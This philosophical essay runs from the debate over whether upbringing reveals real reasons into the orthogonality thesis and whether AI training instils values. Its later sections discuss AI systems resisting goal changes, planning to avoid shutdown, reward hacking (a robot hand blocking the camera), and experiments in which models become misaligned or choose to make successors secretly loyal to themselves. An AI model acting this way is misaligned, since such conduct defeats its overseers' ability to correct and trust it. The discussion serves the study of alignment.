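On the Aristotelian view, a good upbringing enables people to see the reasons there are. But if only people with a good upbringing can tell which reasons those are, the view seems circular, and any family can claim that its own upbringing is good. JoJo's father, for example, could say that ordinary people are too soft to see how contemptible the weak are, and that only a special education like his son's reveals it.

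McDowell agrees that there is no neutral test, but denies that we need one. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, and can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. Similarly, as on Watson's account, people examine each value from the standpoint of their other values, and may eventually revise a great many this way. McDowell thinks the same is true of thinking in general, since nobody can set aside all her beliefs and then check whether science is true.

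In *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), McDowell argues that facts about a species do not by themselves give a reason to any member that can question them. He imagines a wolf that acquires the power of reason. The wolf may accept that wolves need to hunt in packs and still ask why it should join the hunt when it could stay behind and share the meat. If he is right, facts about what human beings need do not by themselves provide a neutral test of a person's ends.

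The image of the ship shows that self-criticism is possible without an outside standpoint, and Huck had evidence he could have used for it. As Clarke notes, he had grown up believing that black people suffer much less than white people when they are separated from their families. Then he heard Jim mourning for his wife and children at night, and decided that Jim cared about them just as much as white people cared about theirs. He could then have questioned the rest of what he had learned. Instead, he eventually concluded that Jim was "white inside", which allowed him to treat Jim as an exception and keep the rest of his beliefs.

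JoJo's values, by contrast, needn't depend on any false belief of that kind. He knows that torture hurts, and that is why he uses it. He can examine his values one by one and find that they all fit together. McDowell can say that JoJo is still wrong, and that people who see this don't need his agreement, just as people who see colours don't need a colour-blind person's agreement. But a colour-blind person can use an instrument to confirm that other people are detecting a real difference between red and green, whereas no instrument would convince JoJo that other people are detecting a reason. McDowell can therefore defend the idea that upbringing can teach people to see real reasons, but he can't prove to an outsider that a particular upbringing has done so.

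### Would fully rational people agree?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that a person has reason to do whatever she would want herself to do in her actual situation if she were fully rational. By this he means that she has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith thinks correct deliberation can change even what people want for its own sake. If a more general desire would explain and unify someone's desires for many similar things, she has grounds for adopting it. She may also have grounds for giving up a desire that fits badly with the rest.

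This demands more than the four requirements of coherence, and it gives us an objection to Parfit's man. He minds pain on six days of the week but not on the seventh, and his desires would be more unified if he minded it every day.

Smith then claims that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. When people argue about whether someone has a reason to do something, they seem to be arguing about one question, and they don't usually settle for "It's a reason for you but not for me." Smith concludes that it is part of our idea of a reason that fully rational people would agree. He also points to people's progress in moral argument, and suggests that many disagreements persist because one side defers to authority or hasn't reflected enough. If he is right, JoJo would lose his desire to torture if he were fully rational, and so he already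 has a reason to stop.

The obvious doubt is that people who start with different desires may end up with different results when they make those desires consistent. Suppose Ruth dislikes mortgages, store cards and unpaid favours, but likes the co-operative, where everyone shares a loan. Tom likes the first three but dislikes the co-operative because he would owe things to so many people. Each can become more consistent by changing only their attitude to the co-operative. Ruth would then dislike all four and Tom would like them all. Each would have a perfectly unified set of desires, but they would still disagree about all four.

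Smith could reply that Ruth and Tom are still far from fully rational. With all the relevant information, they would know what it is like to live free of debt and to live among people who share everything. That might well bring their views closer. It would also make each of them aware that the other had an equally unified view. Smith discusses a successful criminal who thinks he has reason to get rich however much it harms other people, and who keeps this opinion although almost everyone disagrees. Smith calls him intellectually arrogant because he gives other people's opinions no weight.

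But the charge of arrogance is sound only if the criminal and his critics are giving different answers to the same question. If he is only expressing what he wants, their disagreement need not show that he is mistaken, just as Tom's preference for a mortgage doesn't show that Ruth is. Smith can't assume that they are answering the same question without presupposing part of what convergence was supposed to support. More information won't necessarily help either, since JoJo could learn every detail of his prisoners' suffering and enjoy it more.

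Even Parfit's man could unify his desires in two ways: he could start minding pain on Tuesdays, or stop minding it on the other days. The first is the smaller change only because he already minds pain on six days of the week. For someone who minded pain only on Tuesdays, the smaller change would be to stop minding it altogether.

Smith admitted that convergence might fail. He thought we can find out only by continuing to argue, and that if fully rational people would not agree, there are no reasons of the kind we take ourselves to be arguing about. Street would say that there are still reasons, but that they vary with what each person values. Her answer suits step 4 much better. It also means that if JoJo's values are as coherent as they seem, he has no reason to let anybody go.

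## The orthogonality of intelligence and goals

Smith expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires, but we can't check this because nobody is fully rational. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have similarly asked whether a machine that became much better at reasoning than any human would come to want what is worth wanting. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) answered that it need not. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

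"Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, nearly every point would represent a possible mind. One is the paperclip maximizer, a machine far more intelligent than any person, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might turn all the matter it could reach, including human bodies, into paperclips without hating anybody. Bostrom also mentions machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate digits of pi.

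He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might have no room to store complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which is roughly instrumental rationality. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more. Parfit, for instance, thought it irrational to be indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no side on that. He needs only the claim that someone with this indifference isn't necessarily unintelligent, since they could still be excellent at planning. Similarly, even if there are moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and act on, a machine could plan superbly without being able to grasp them.

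Bostrom's reason for this choice is practical. To predict what a machine will do, people need to know how well it can pursue its goals, not whether it deserves to be called rational. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety, points out that a stricter definition of "intelligence" would not make a paperclip maximizer any less powerful. But the thesis therefore can't settle the dispute between Parfit and Street, because it is compatible both with the view that some ends are irrational and with the view that none are.

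### Why intelligence might go with any goal

People tend to imagine other minds as variations on their own. Bostrom points out that the brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill would look almost identical under a microscope, though their minds seem very different to us. He also quotes Yudkowsky on old science-fiction magazine covers, which showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if an insect-like alien would find them attractive. Even an alien would presumably have evolved, and so might care about food, injury and its young, but a machine need not care about any of these. This is a good reason not to assume that machines will have human motives, though it is very general, since the same reasoning suggests that for almost any property one can name, some possible mind has it.

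Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act gives the thesis more specific support. If he was right, a machine could learn everything there is to know without acquiring a new final goal. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. The machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override any motive its beliefs produced, or it might become very intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate people.

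Arbital's main argument starts by supposing that aliens credibly offer to pay a million dollars for every paperclip people make. We could work out how to make a great many without special difficulty. We would still eat, and we would research better methods if the extra paperclips justified the effort. Someone paid to make paperclips and someone who wants them for their own sake must answer the same practical questions about how many a plan will produce and whether another plan would produce more. So an agent could apply the same reasoning to making paperclips without being paid. The argument doesn't cover goals that no payment would help us reach, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

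A paperclip maximizer could be a good scientist even though it has no curiosity. If studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips, a good enough planner would see this and study it.

Arbital argues that even a machine this intelligent would be unlikely to drop its goal after thinking about it. Its example is Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. If somebody offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people, he will refuse it, because he expects that taking it would lead to murders. In the same way, a paperclip maximizer would judge a proposed change to its goal by how many paperclips would result, and nearly always reject it. Bostrom allows for exceptions here too, since an agent might change a final goal to win others' trust, or because one of its final goals is to become, say, more compassionate. Ruth is a bit like this when she goes to the co-operative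 hoping to care about something she doesn't yet care about.

### Armstrong's three steps

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) defends a narrower version of the thesis that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to handle. He argues that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal, making the case first in theory, then for human-level agents, and finally for agents beyond that level.

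The theoretical step starts from AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives as well as possible. No computer could run AIXI, but the description works for any signal. Armstrong then imagines giving an agent with unlimited resources the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal, G. If no efficient machine could have goal G, this designer would fail. A rich human society strongly motivated to achieve G would also be unable to pursue it effectively, since such a society would itself be an efficient agent with that goal. Armstrong thinks this runs counter to everything we know about human nature.

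If people could build a machine about as capable as an average person, Armstrong thinks they could probably give it most of the goals that human beings have had, from a saint's to a serial killer's. They could also go beyond those goals by using threats. People will do almost anything with a gun to their head, and the threat changes what they are trying to do without making them less clever. A designer could build a similar threat into the machine, with a simple part that checks whether there are more paperclips and punishes the clever part if there aren't. The clever part would then devote all its skill to making paperclips.

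This arrangement works only if the hostage cannot outwit the gunman, so the last step, to machines more intelligent than any person, is the hardest. Perhaps any process that produced such a machine would also push it towards a small set of goals. In reply, Armstrong quotes a commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. He also argues that designers with other goals would try to prevent the push, so it would have to work even if they knew about it in advance.

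His best argument about such machines uses what he calls an oracle, a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose somebody connects an oracle to an ordinary machine whose goal is to make paperclips. The ordinary machine asks the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then takes the one that would produce the most paperclips. Together they are a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Anyone who denies that the pair could exist has to deny that anybody could build an oracle. But any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions, and it is hard to see why only machines with certain goals could have this ability.

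Armstrong argues that high intelligence puts very little constraint on the final goals of machines that people could build. This is weaker than the thesis itself, which he doesn't claim to have proved for such machines.

### Possible, likely and easy

Several different claims go by the name of orthogonality, or follow it closely in arguments about the dangers of AI:

| Claim | Applied to paperclips |
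|---|---|
| Weak form | Some possible superintelligence wants only paperclips. |
| Strong form | Wanting paperclips for their own sake need not make a mind any more complicated or less efficient than being paid to make them. |
| Likelihood | The machines people actually build are likely to have goals as strange as this. |
| Ease of design | Anyone who could build a superintelligence could easily give it the goal they chose. |

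The weak and strong forms come from Arbital, and both are about which designs are possible. Neither implies the claim about likelihood, just as being able to shuffle a pack of cards into perfect order doesn't make that result likely. Bostrom explicitly denies that his thesis implies the claim about ease of design. He says it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human values, but this is a further claim that needs its own evidence. Armstrong thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers, who can't rely on intelligence to give a machine good goals.

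*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the claim about possibility and then writing as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated. The criticism is fair when people do this, because estimating how likely a paperclip maximizer is requires knowing how people will build machines and how that process will affect the machines' goals.

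### What the thesis does to the four steps

If a paperclip maximizer is possible, it would satisfy step 1 better than any human being, even though it would have had no childhood. Its preferences need not contain a cycle that a dealer could exploit. With only one final goal, it would never have to weigh independence against give-and-take.

Whether a paperclip maximizer has values depends on what counts as a value. In a thin sense it has exactly one, because it ranks all its options by a lasting, general standard, the number of paperclips. But in that sense every agent with a final goal has a value, so step 2 excludes nothing. On Watson's account, a person's values are the ends she would defend in a cool moment as part of a good life. A paperclip maximizer could plan superbly without any view about the good life. So step 2 is either trivial or not a condition of acting effectively. Step 3 isn't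 a condition either, because a machine that nobody brought up could reason from its goal as well as anyone.

A defender can reasonably reply that steps 2 and 3 were only about human beings. The thesis doesn't contradict those steps if they just describe where people's goals come from. But they can't also be part of what rationality is, because on the instrumental view, the same actions would be rational for a machine that had acquired Ruth's goals in a factory.

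The thesis also undermines the hope that intelligence will correct a bad upbringing. If JoJo, the dictator's son, were cleverer, he might just get better at finding dissidents rather than see through his father's lessons. Intelligence can correct false beliefs learned in childhood, like Ruth's about how often borrowers lose their homes, but JoJo's cruelty doesn't depend on any false beliefs. Clever people may still be kinder than others on average. Armstrong observes that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, but a few famous examples are weak evidence against this.

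According to both the thesis and the four steps, reasoning starts from goals that the reasoner did not choose. Ruth didn't choose to grow up with a horror of debt, and a paperclip maximizer wouldn't have chosen its goal of making paperclips. But Ruth has begun to reconsider her value, whereas the machine has a reason to protect its goal from any change. Step 4 gives no grounds for saying that Ruth is doing better than the machine.

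### Two senses of intelligence

In 2021 the philosophers Müller and Cannon argued that "intelligence" has two senses in the case for AI as a threat to human survival. One premise is that people may well create a superintelligence that nobody can control. Here the word means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level. In the other premise, the orthogonality thesis, it means only skill at achieving goals. But a machine that surpasses us at everything would also be better at thinking about ethics and which goals are worth having. It should therefore realise that making paperclips does not justify killing people.

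The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that both premises require only skill at achieving goals. He grants that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and might sometimes do so. But to decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, it needs a standard for what is better. Its standard at that moment is the number of paperclips, so it should nearly always keep its current goal.

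Müller and Cannon consider a machine that wants only to win at the board game Go. If it can realise that it won't win once somebody turns it off, they ask, why can't it also realise that killing everyone has negative utility? Häggström replies that it can consider this thought as well as we can, but will accept it only if it is true. Intelligence should make a machine less likely to believe falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For the Go player, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero if it doesn't change the number of wins.

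That answers the charge that defenders of orthogonality arbitrarily forbid the machine certain thoughts. But Müller and Cannon presumably meant that killing everyone is bad regardless of what the machine wants. Häggström also considers this reading, and replies that if "negative utility" means more suffering than pleasure in the world, the machine may well agree that killing everyone has negative utility and still have no reason to care.

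The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and adopt a worthier goal. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only that of making them until it found something worthier. Ruth's change of mind raised the same difficulty, because if her old values already supported the new one, her values had not really changed. Häggström later conceded that his answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a final goal can stay fixed.

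He also suggests that people change their goals readily because they are confused about what they want, and that this need not mean they are more intelligent. He says the closest human equivalent to a machine with a steady goal is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The comparison makes the machine look worse than he seems to intend. On Watson's account, the addict may hate what he is doing because his craving conflicts with his values. A paperclip maximizer has no other values that could lead it to reject its goal, so we can't tell from its steadiness whether it has thought more clearly than we have or just has fewer values to reason from.

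### Knowing what is right

Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon allows for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anybody wants. If there are such facts, a superintelligence might discover them and change its goals. Häggström points out that for this to happen, moral realism would have to be true, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn the facts, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but he admits that most of his argument fails if it is.

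Even then, people might not be safe. If the moral truth is that there should be as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might conclude that human brains produce it inefficiently, and use their matter for something else.

The claim that moral knowledge motivates is a form of moral internalism. In its strong form, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey in which 41% of the philosophers who specialise in such questions accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism. The figures don't show how many accept both, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

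Dung argues that even strong internalism would not make a superintelligence moral. His example is the amoralist, someone who understands morality very well and is completely unmoved by it. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who writes excellent papers and gives good advice. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making real moral judgements, perhaps because she uses "ought" only to report what other people call right. A superintelligence might likewise say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism would imply only that the machine didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung does not find comforting.

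McDowell would probably say that the professor, like JoJo, fails to see something real. Dung could agree, because a machine that failed to see it might be no worse at making paperclips. The dispute is then about whether a mind can lack moral sensitivity and still be good at everything else. Peter Railton has suggested that the two may be hard to separate, because learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. Dung replies that this evidence concerns the ability to reason about morality, which an agent can have without wanting to act on it.

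Dung says that to change his mind, a critic would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He thinks current methods of training machines suggest otherwise, but he leaves open whether an agent could learn to solve the whole range of complex real-world problems no matter what goal it pursued.

### Goals that change with understanding

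In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Jessica Taylor questions an assumption both sides have made so far, that a mind's beliefs, which improve as it becomes more intelligent, are separate from its goals, which may stay the same. Taylor thinks many parts of a mind are neither purely beliefs nor purely goals, so values tend to change as intelligence increases but don't all converge on the same point. Taylor calls this relationship oblique because it lies between the orthogonal view, in which values don't depend on intelligence, and the diagonal view, in which they converge as intelligence increases.

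Taylor argues that people express goals in terms of what they think exists, and that intelligent agents keep revising their view of what exists. Ruth's value of owing nobody anything is an everyday example. As a child she thought of debt as something that happened when a bill came and her father couldn't pay it. As an adult she learns that she owes the electricity company for power she has already used, and that her landlord owes her a deposit. If she still wants to owe nobody anything, she has to decide whether that rules out electricity. She could decide that it does, or that only loans count, or only loans she might be unable to repay. Her old value doesn't determine which interpretation is faithful to it. A paperclip maximizer would have a similar problem once its physics no longer included objects like paperclips. Taylor knows of no satisfactory method for translating an old goal into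 a new picture of the world.

Another argument starts from the formula for expected utility. If we double the probability of some state of the world and halve the utility of everything that happens in it, the product of the two is the same. The table applies this idea to Ruth's choice between borrowing and renting, where the result depends on her future income:

| | If her income holds up | If her income falls | Expected utility |
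|---|---|---|---|
| **First Ruth: probability** | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Utility of borrowing | 60 | 0 | 54 |
| Utility of renting | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| **Second Ruth: probability** | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Utility of borrowing | 108 | 0 | 54 |
| Utility of renting | 54 | 6 | 30 |

The first Ruth is confident about her income. The second thinks it could go either way but cares much less about what happens if it falls, so the two will choose alike. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also allowed several Ruths with the same behaviour, but most of those were absurd, whereas both of these are rational. If more intelligence would change the second Ruth's beliefs, and we can redescribe part of those beliefs as values, it is unclear which of her values are supposed to stay fixed. Taylor points out that Arbital's story about the aliens relies on the same exchange, replacing a strange goal with a strange belief about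 who will pay for paperclips.

Taylor anticipates the objection that an agent's goals and most basic assumptions might stay fixed while its other beliefs improve, but doubts that real minds are divided this way. Human brains in particular don't seem to be. People's values change when they talk and reflect, and it is hard to describe that change as learning more about how to get what they always wanted.

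These arguments bear mainly on the strong form of orthogonality, because they suggest that some goals suit an intelligent mind better than others. In a comment on Taylor's post, Wei Dai replied that superintelligences could still end up with different values, only some of them good, so it matters just as much which values a machine ends up with. That seems right. Taylor's view also bears on step 1, where we judge a person's actions by her goals, given her beliefs, as if we could list the two separately. If we can't, a value that Ruth acquired as a child will change as she learns about the world, and there may be no particular day on which she revised it.

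### Which goals survive

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, builds on Taylor's view. Its author accepts that a paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't bring human morality with it. But minds also have to survive, improve themselves and compete. To keep its goal, a paperclip maximizer must work out again what counts as a paperclip each time its understanding of physics changes, and refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. These demands put it at a disadvantage, so it may lose to rivals that want intelligence and power for their own sake. The author therefore expects the winners to want more intelligence, which might be just as bad for humans.

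An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, makes a similar argument and compares giving a machine a goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but once it falls it won't stand up again by itself.

According to the 2026 post, the best objection is that a machine with a foolish goal may need to win only once. If it took control of everything before it had serious rivals, nobody would be left to outcompete it. The post replies that keeping control forever would be extremely difficult and would require more and more intelligence. This doesn't answer the objection, because the machine could become more intelligent to protect its paperclips.

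One commenter pointed out that ants have been enormously successful without being clever, and suggested that swarms of simple, fast-breeding programs might beat intelligent ones. The author answered that ants aren't competing with us for control, and that we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Others complained that the post attacks a claim nobody makes, since the thesis concerns what someone who fully understood intelligence could design, not what would emerge from a struggle. Arbital supports them by describing the thesis as a statement about possible designs, so the post is better read as an argument about what is likely.

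The author also thinks it odd to imagine a machine that could conquer the world but never notice that its goal was an accident of its training. A commenter replied that it would notice and not care, just as people know that evolution gave them their values and care about them anyway. Vavova's rule supports the commenter. Learning where a value came from is a reason for doubt only if it is evidence of a mistake, and wanting paperclips isn't a mistake by the machine's own standard.

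The post lists observations that would count against its claim, such as increasingly capable models keeping to their exact training targets while their understanding of the world changes. But even if the post is right about which goals survive, the others aren't necessarily irrational. If people who borrow end up owning every house in Ruth's town, that is bad luck for families like hers, and fewer children may grow up with her value, but it doesn't show that she was wrong to hold it.

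### Knowing what is relevant

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) tries to do what Dung asked of critics by arguing that intelligence can't work without values. An agent that considered every possibility before acting would never act. He estimates that a chess game offers about 30 moves at each of 60 turns, which makes 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and chess is much simpler than life. Philosophers and AI researchers call this the frame problem. Living things avoid it because their values filter what they notice. For example, an animal that finds a berry bitter spits it out without reviewing the consequences of eating it.

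Heylighen thinks a paperclip maximizer with one goal and no other values would have no such filter. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider an endless list of things, such as rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how its remedies might interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal, for instance, stops termites but invites rust. He concludes that no physically possible computer could work like this. Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, avoid the problem by learning from human writing which next steps people would find plausible. In his view they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so if one were designing a paperclip factory, the idea of using people as raw material would never come up.

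Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent can't examine everything, and Armstrong's oracle would have the same difficulty, since every action has more consequences than any answer could mention. But Heylighen defines values broadly, as systematic preferences, and the preferences that solve the frame problem need not be final goals. Chess programs beat every human player without searching all 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they score positions by rules of thumb that serve the single goal of winning. Heylighen says that such rules rarely carry over from one kind of problem to another, which may be why general intelligence is hard to build. Yet the same sense of relevance can serve different goals. A burglar judges what is relevant about a house using mostly the same common sense as the owner, but for a different purpose. A machine could presumably learn what people find relevant and use that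 to make paperclips. Whether language models also adopt the values in the texts they learn from is an empirical question.

His argument is more convincing about people. Step 1 takes a person's beliefs as given. But if values also filter what people notice, the upbringing that gave Ruth her values has affected her beliefs too. If a bank gave her and Tom the same mortgage leaflet, she might remember the page about missed payments while he remembered the one about fixed rates. Each could then make a rational decision from what they remembered, and neither would have reason to suspect they had missed a page.

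## Whether training gives AI systems values as upbringing does

If a machine won't get good final goals from being intelligent, its builders have to provide them. One old proposal is to raise the machine like a child, with kind but occasionally strict parents. This assumes something like step 3 and extends it from children to anything that can learn.

### The detached lever

Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that this proposal confuses a lever with the machine it controls. He took the image from a television story someone had described to him, in which the heroes capture an alien spaceship that can fly through asteroids, find the lever that makes it do this, and carry the lever to their own ship, which can then do it too. A real lever would do nothing without the machinery behind it. Yudkowsky thought kind parenting was such a lever. It works on children because evolution has equipped them to respond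 to it, for instance by returning kindness for kindness. People overlook these evolved responses because every child has them, and notice only the parenting, which varies between families.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is language. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of makeshift languages turn it into a new language with a proper grammar, so some of what they end up speaking was never in their surroundings. He added that a trait that responds to the environment usually takes more machinery than the same trait without the response. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything required for growing fur, plus something that detects cold and triggers the growth. He thought it would be easier to build a machine that is always kind than one that becomes kind if its parents are. A paperclip maximizer raised by loving parents would still maximize paperclips.

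The evidence on human families gives this objection some support. Ruth and Anna had the same parents and nearly the same evolved machinery, yet only one came to dislike debt. We should expect the same treatment to have much less effect on something without that machinery.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether everyone could at least agree that a grown machine would depend on the environment it was raised in. Yudkowsky replied that it would, but only in the way its programmers had made it depend. This is true, but it leaves open how much the programmers would have to specify. Another reader pointed out that a machine that can multiply 7 by 8 and 432 by 8,902, but not 6 by 13, is probably more complex to build than one that can do all three. A general method can be simpler than a list of particular abilities. If programmers can build a general method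 of learning, they may not need to write a separate response to kind parents, although the same method could presumably learn from cruel ones.

### Learning from human text

Large language models learn by a general method. In pretraining, developers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside the model to make it better at predicting the next word in text that people have written. In post-training, they train it further on sample conversations and on people's judgements of its answers. The model has no evolved response to kindness, but the people who wrote the text had one, and their writing is full of examples of people responding to one another. A model could learn to reproduce those responses without the mechanisms that produced them in people.

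Heylighen argues that models absorb human values because people who write for the public mostly express views their readers will find acceptable. A model that has to continue the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will therefore produce something like "morally wrong", and is extremely unlikely to approve of the killing. He says that such a model has "acquired preferences" but not "inherent values". A thirsty animal looks for water because living things have to keep themselves going, whereas a model stops when its data centre loses power and does nothing to restore it. Heylighen concludes that we have no reason to fear that language models will want to dominate us.

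His premise doesn't support such a reassuring conclusion. Human writing also describes people who want to survive, get rich and defeat their rivals, and a model that absorbs human preferences could absorb these. It might then produce a good plan for avoiding shutdown without any drive to survive. The plan could harm people who got in its way whether the preference behind it was acquired or inherent.

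*Nature < Nurture for AIs* is more optimistic about upbringing. It argues that training data and methods matter more to a capable AI than its hardware and architecture, so safety researchers should try to be good parents. It also argues that minds that work well tend to resemble each other. Accurate image-recognition networks, for instance, tend to develop similar internal detectors for curves. The essay suggests that values may converge too, since they are built out of concepts. It argues that octopuses that invented language models would probably have reasonably human values, because they would have needed computers, factories and worldwide trade, and so would have learned to cooperate on a huge scale.

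This is an odd argument for good parenting, because the octopuses acquire human values without any human influence. If competence alone produced good values, upbringing would hardly matter. The essay concedes that a civilization of paperclip makers might also cooperate well, and that an AI could become powerful enough to destroy people long before competition made it wise. It gives researchers the job of making sure that AI becomes wise before it becomes that powerful, and parenting would matter for that job.

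### Values from reinforcement

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people could get their values from general learning. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner was working, describes values as influences on a person's decisions, activated by particular contexts. Reinforcement creates these influences, or "shards". When somebody sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds and strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations.

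*Shard Theory* describes how such an influence could come to guide planning. A baby who likes juice first learns to grab the pouch, then to move around to look for it, and eventually to work out where it might be. The theory would also explain why Ruth might refuse a mortgage but sign up for a store card, because a bank, unlike a clothes shop, resembles the situations in which her parents praised her for being careful.

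An essay from the same series, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, gives a reason to think evolution could not have specified human values in detail. Each brain has to learn the concept of death and probably doesn't store it in a predictable place, so the genome can't contain instructions to find it and attach fear to it. If this is right, the machinery behind Yudkowsky's lever must be fairly general, which might make it easier to imitate.

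*The heritability of human values* criticises shard theory on the basis of behaviour genetics. Twin studies have found that genes account for some of the differences in people's values, which may seem hard to explain if values come from reinforcement. A defender can reply that mathematical ability is also partly heritable, even though genes do not encode knowledge of algebra. Genes could affect how readily people learn something without specifying what they learn.

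That reply seems good enough to defend the theory, but a weaker form of Yudkowsky's objection still applies. A friend's smile can reinforce a thought only if the brain already treats smiles as rewarding. Somebody has to choose a machine's rewards, and it is easy to choose the wrong ones. In one well-known case, people rewarded a simulated robot hand for appearing to grasp an object, and it learned to place itself between the object and the camera. Heylighen calls this kind of failure reward hacking. Children can similarly learn to look generous, but the brothers and sisters they live with notice the pretence.

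"Values" also has a looser meaning in shard theory than in the four steps. A shard is anything that influences decisions in some context, so it could be a principle that Ruth would defend or her wince at the word "mortgage". Watson would count only the principle as a value. If training gave a machine shards, we would still have to ask whether any of them were more than trained reactions.

### Changing what a model learns from

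Developers can train a model again on different material, so researchers can test how the material affects its conduct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models, training them further on a small, specialised set of examples in which an AI assistant wrote computer code with security flaws. The fine-tuned models wrote insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the flaws as educational material.

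The educational examples are the most informative part of the experiment because they show that the flaws alone didn't cause the wider change. Similar flaws had no such effect when they served an innocent purpose. Children's reactions to a rule similarly depend on what they think of the parent who enforces it. Perhaps the models learned something general, such as to write as a malicious assistant would. An actor can play a villain for years without becoming one, so this needn't mean that the models came to value harm.

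Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied an earlier stage of training. Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, is about machines that deceive their makers or seize power. The researchers tested whether training models on this material makes them more likely to behave that way. They compared four models of the same design, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI by discarding about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total and described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

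The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly to the model's own. Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents covered situations like these. Another 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training.

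| What the model learned from | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with little about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

With two options, a model that ignored the scenario would choose the bad action about 50% of the time, so 51% looks more like no preference than a preference for bad actions. The documents about bad behaviour made no difference to the textbook scenarios. The documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even on scenarios they didn't cover. Removing discussion of AI also helped, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse.

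These results complicate Heylighen's claim that models will give ethical answers by default. In his example, nearly everyone who completes the sentence would condemn the killing, but people have written far more varied endings to text about what an AI would do. A model may therefore learn decent values for humans and much worse ones for machines.

The effects lasted through post-training. All four models received the same post-training and were then instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained only on ordinary text. Unexpectedly, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better after post-training than the one trained only on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily suppress a kind of behaviour that a model has already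 learned to represent. If so, leaving bad behaviour out of the training text isn't always the best way to make a model behave well. Even their documents about good behaviour often described an AI that considered a bad action and explained why it wouldn't take it.

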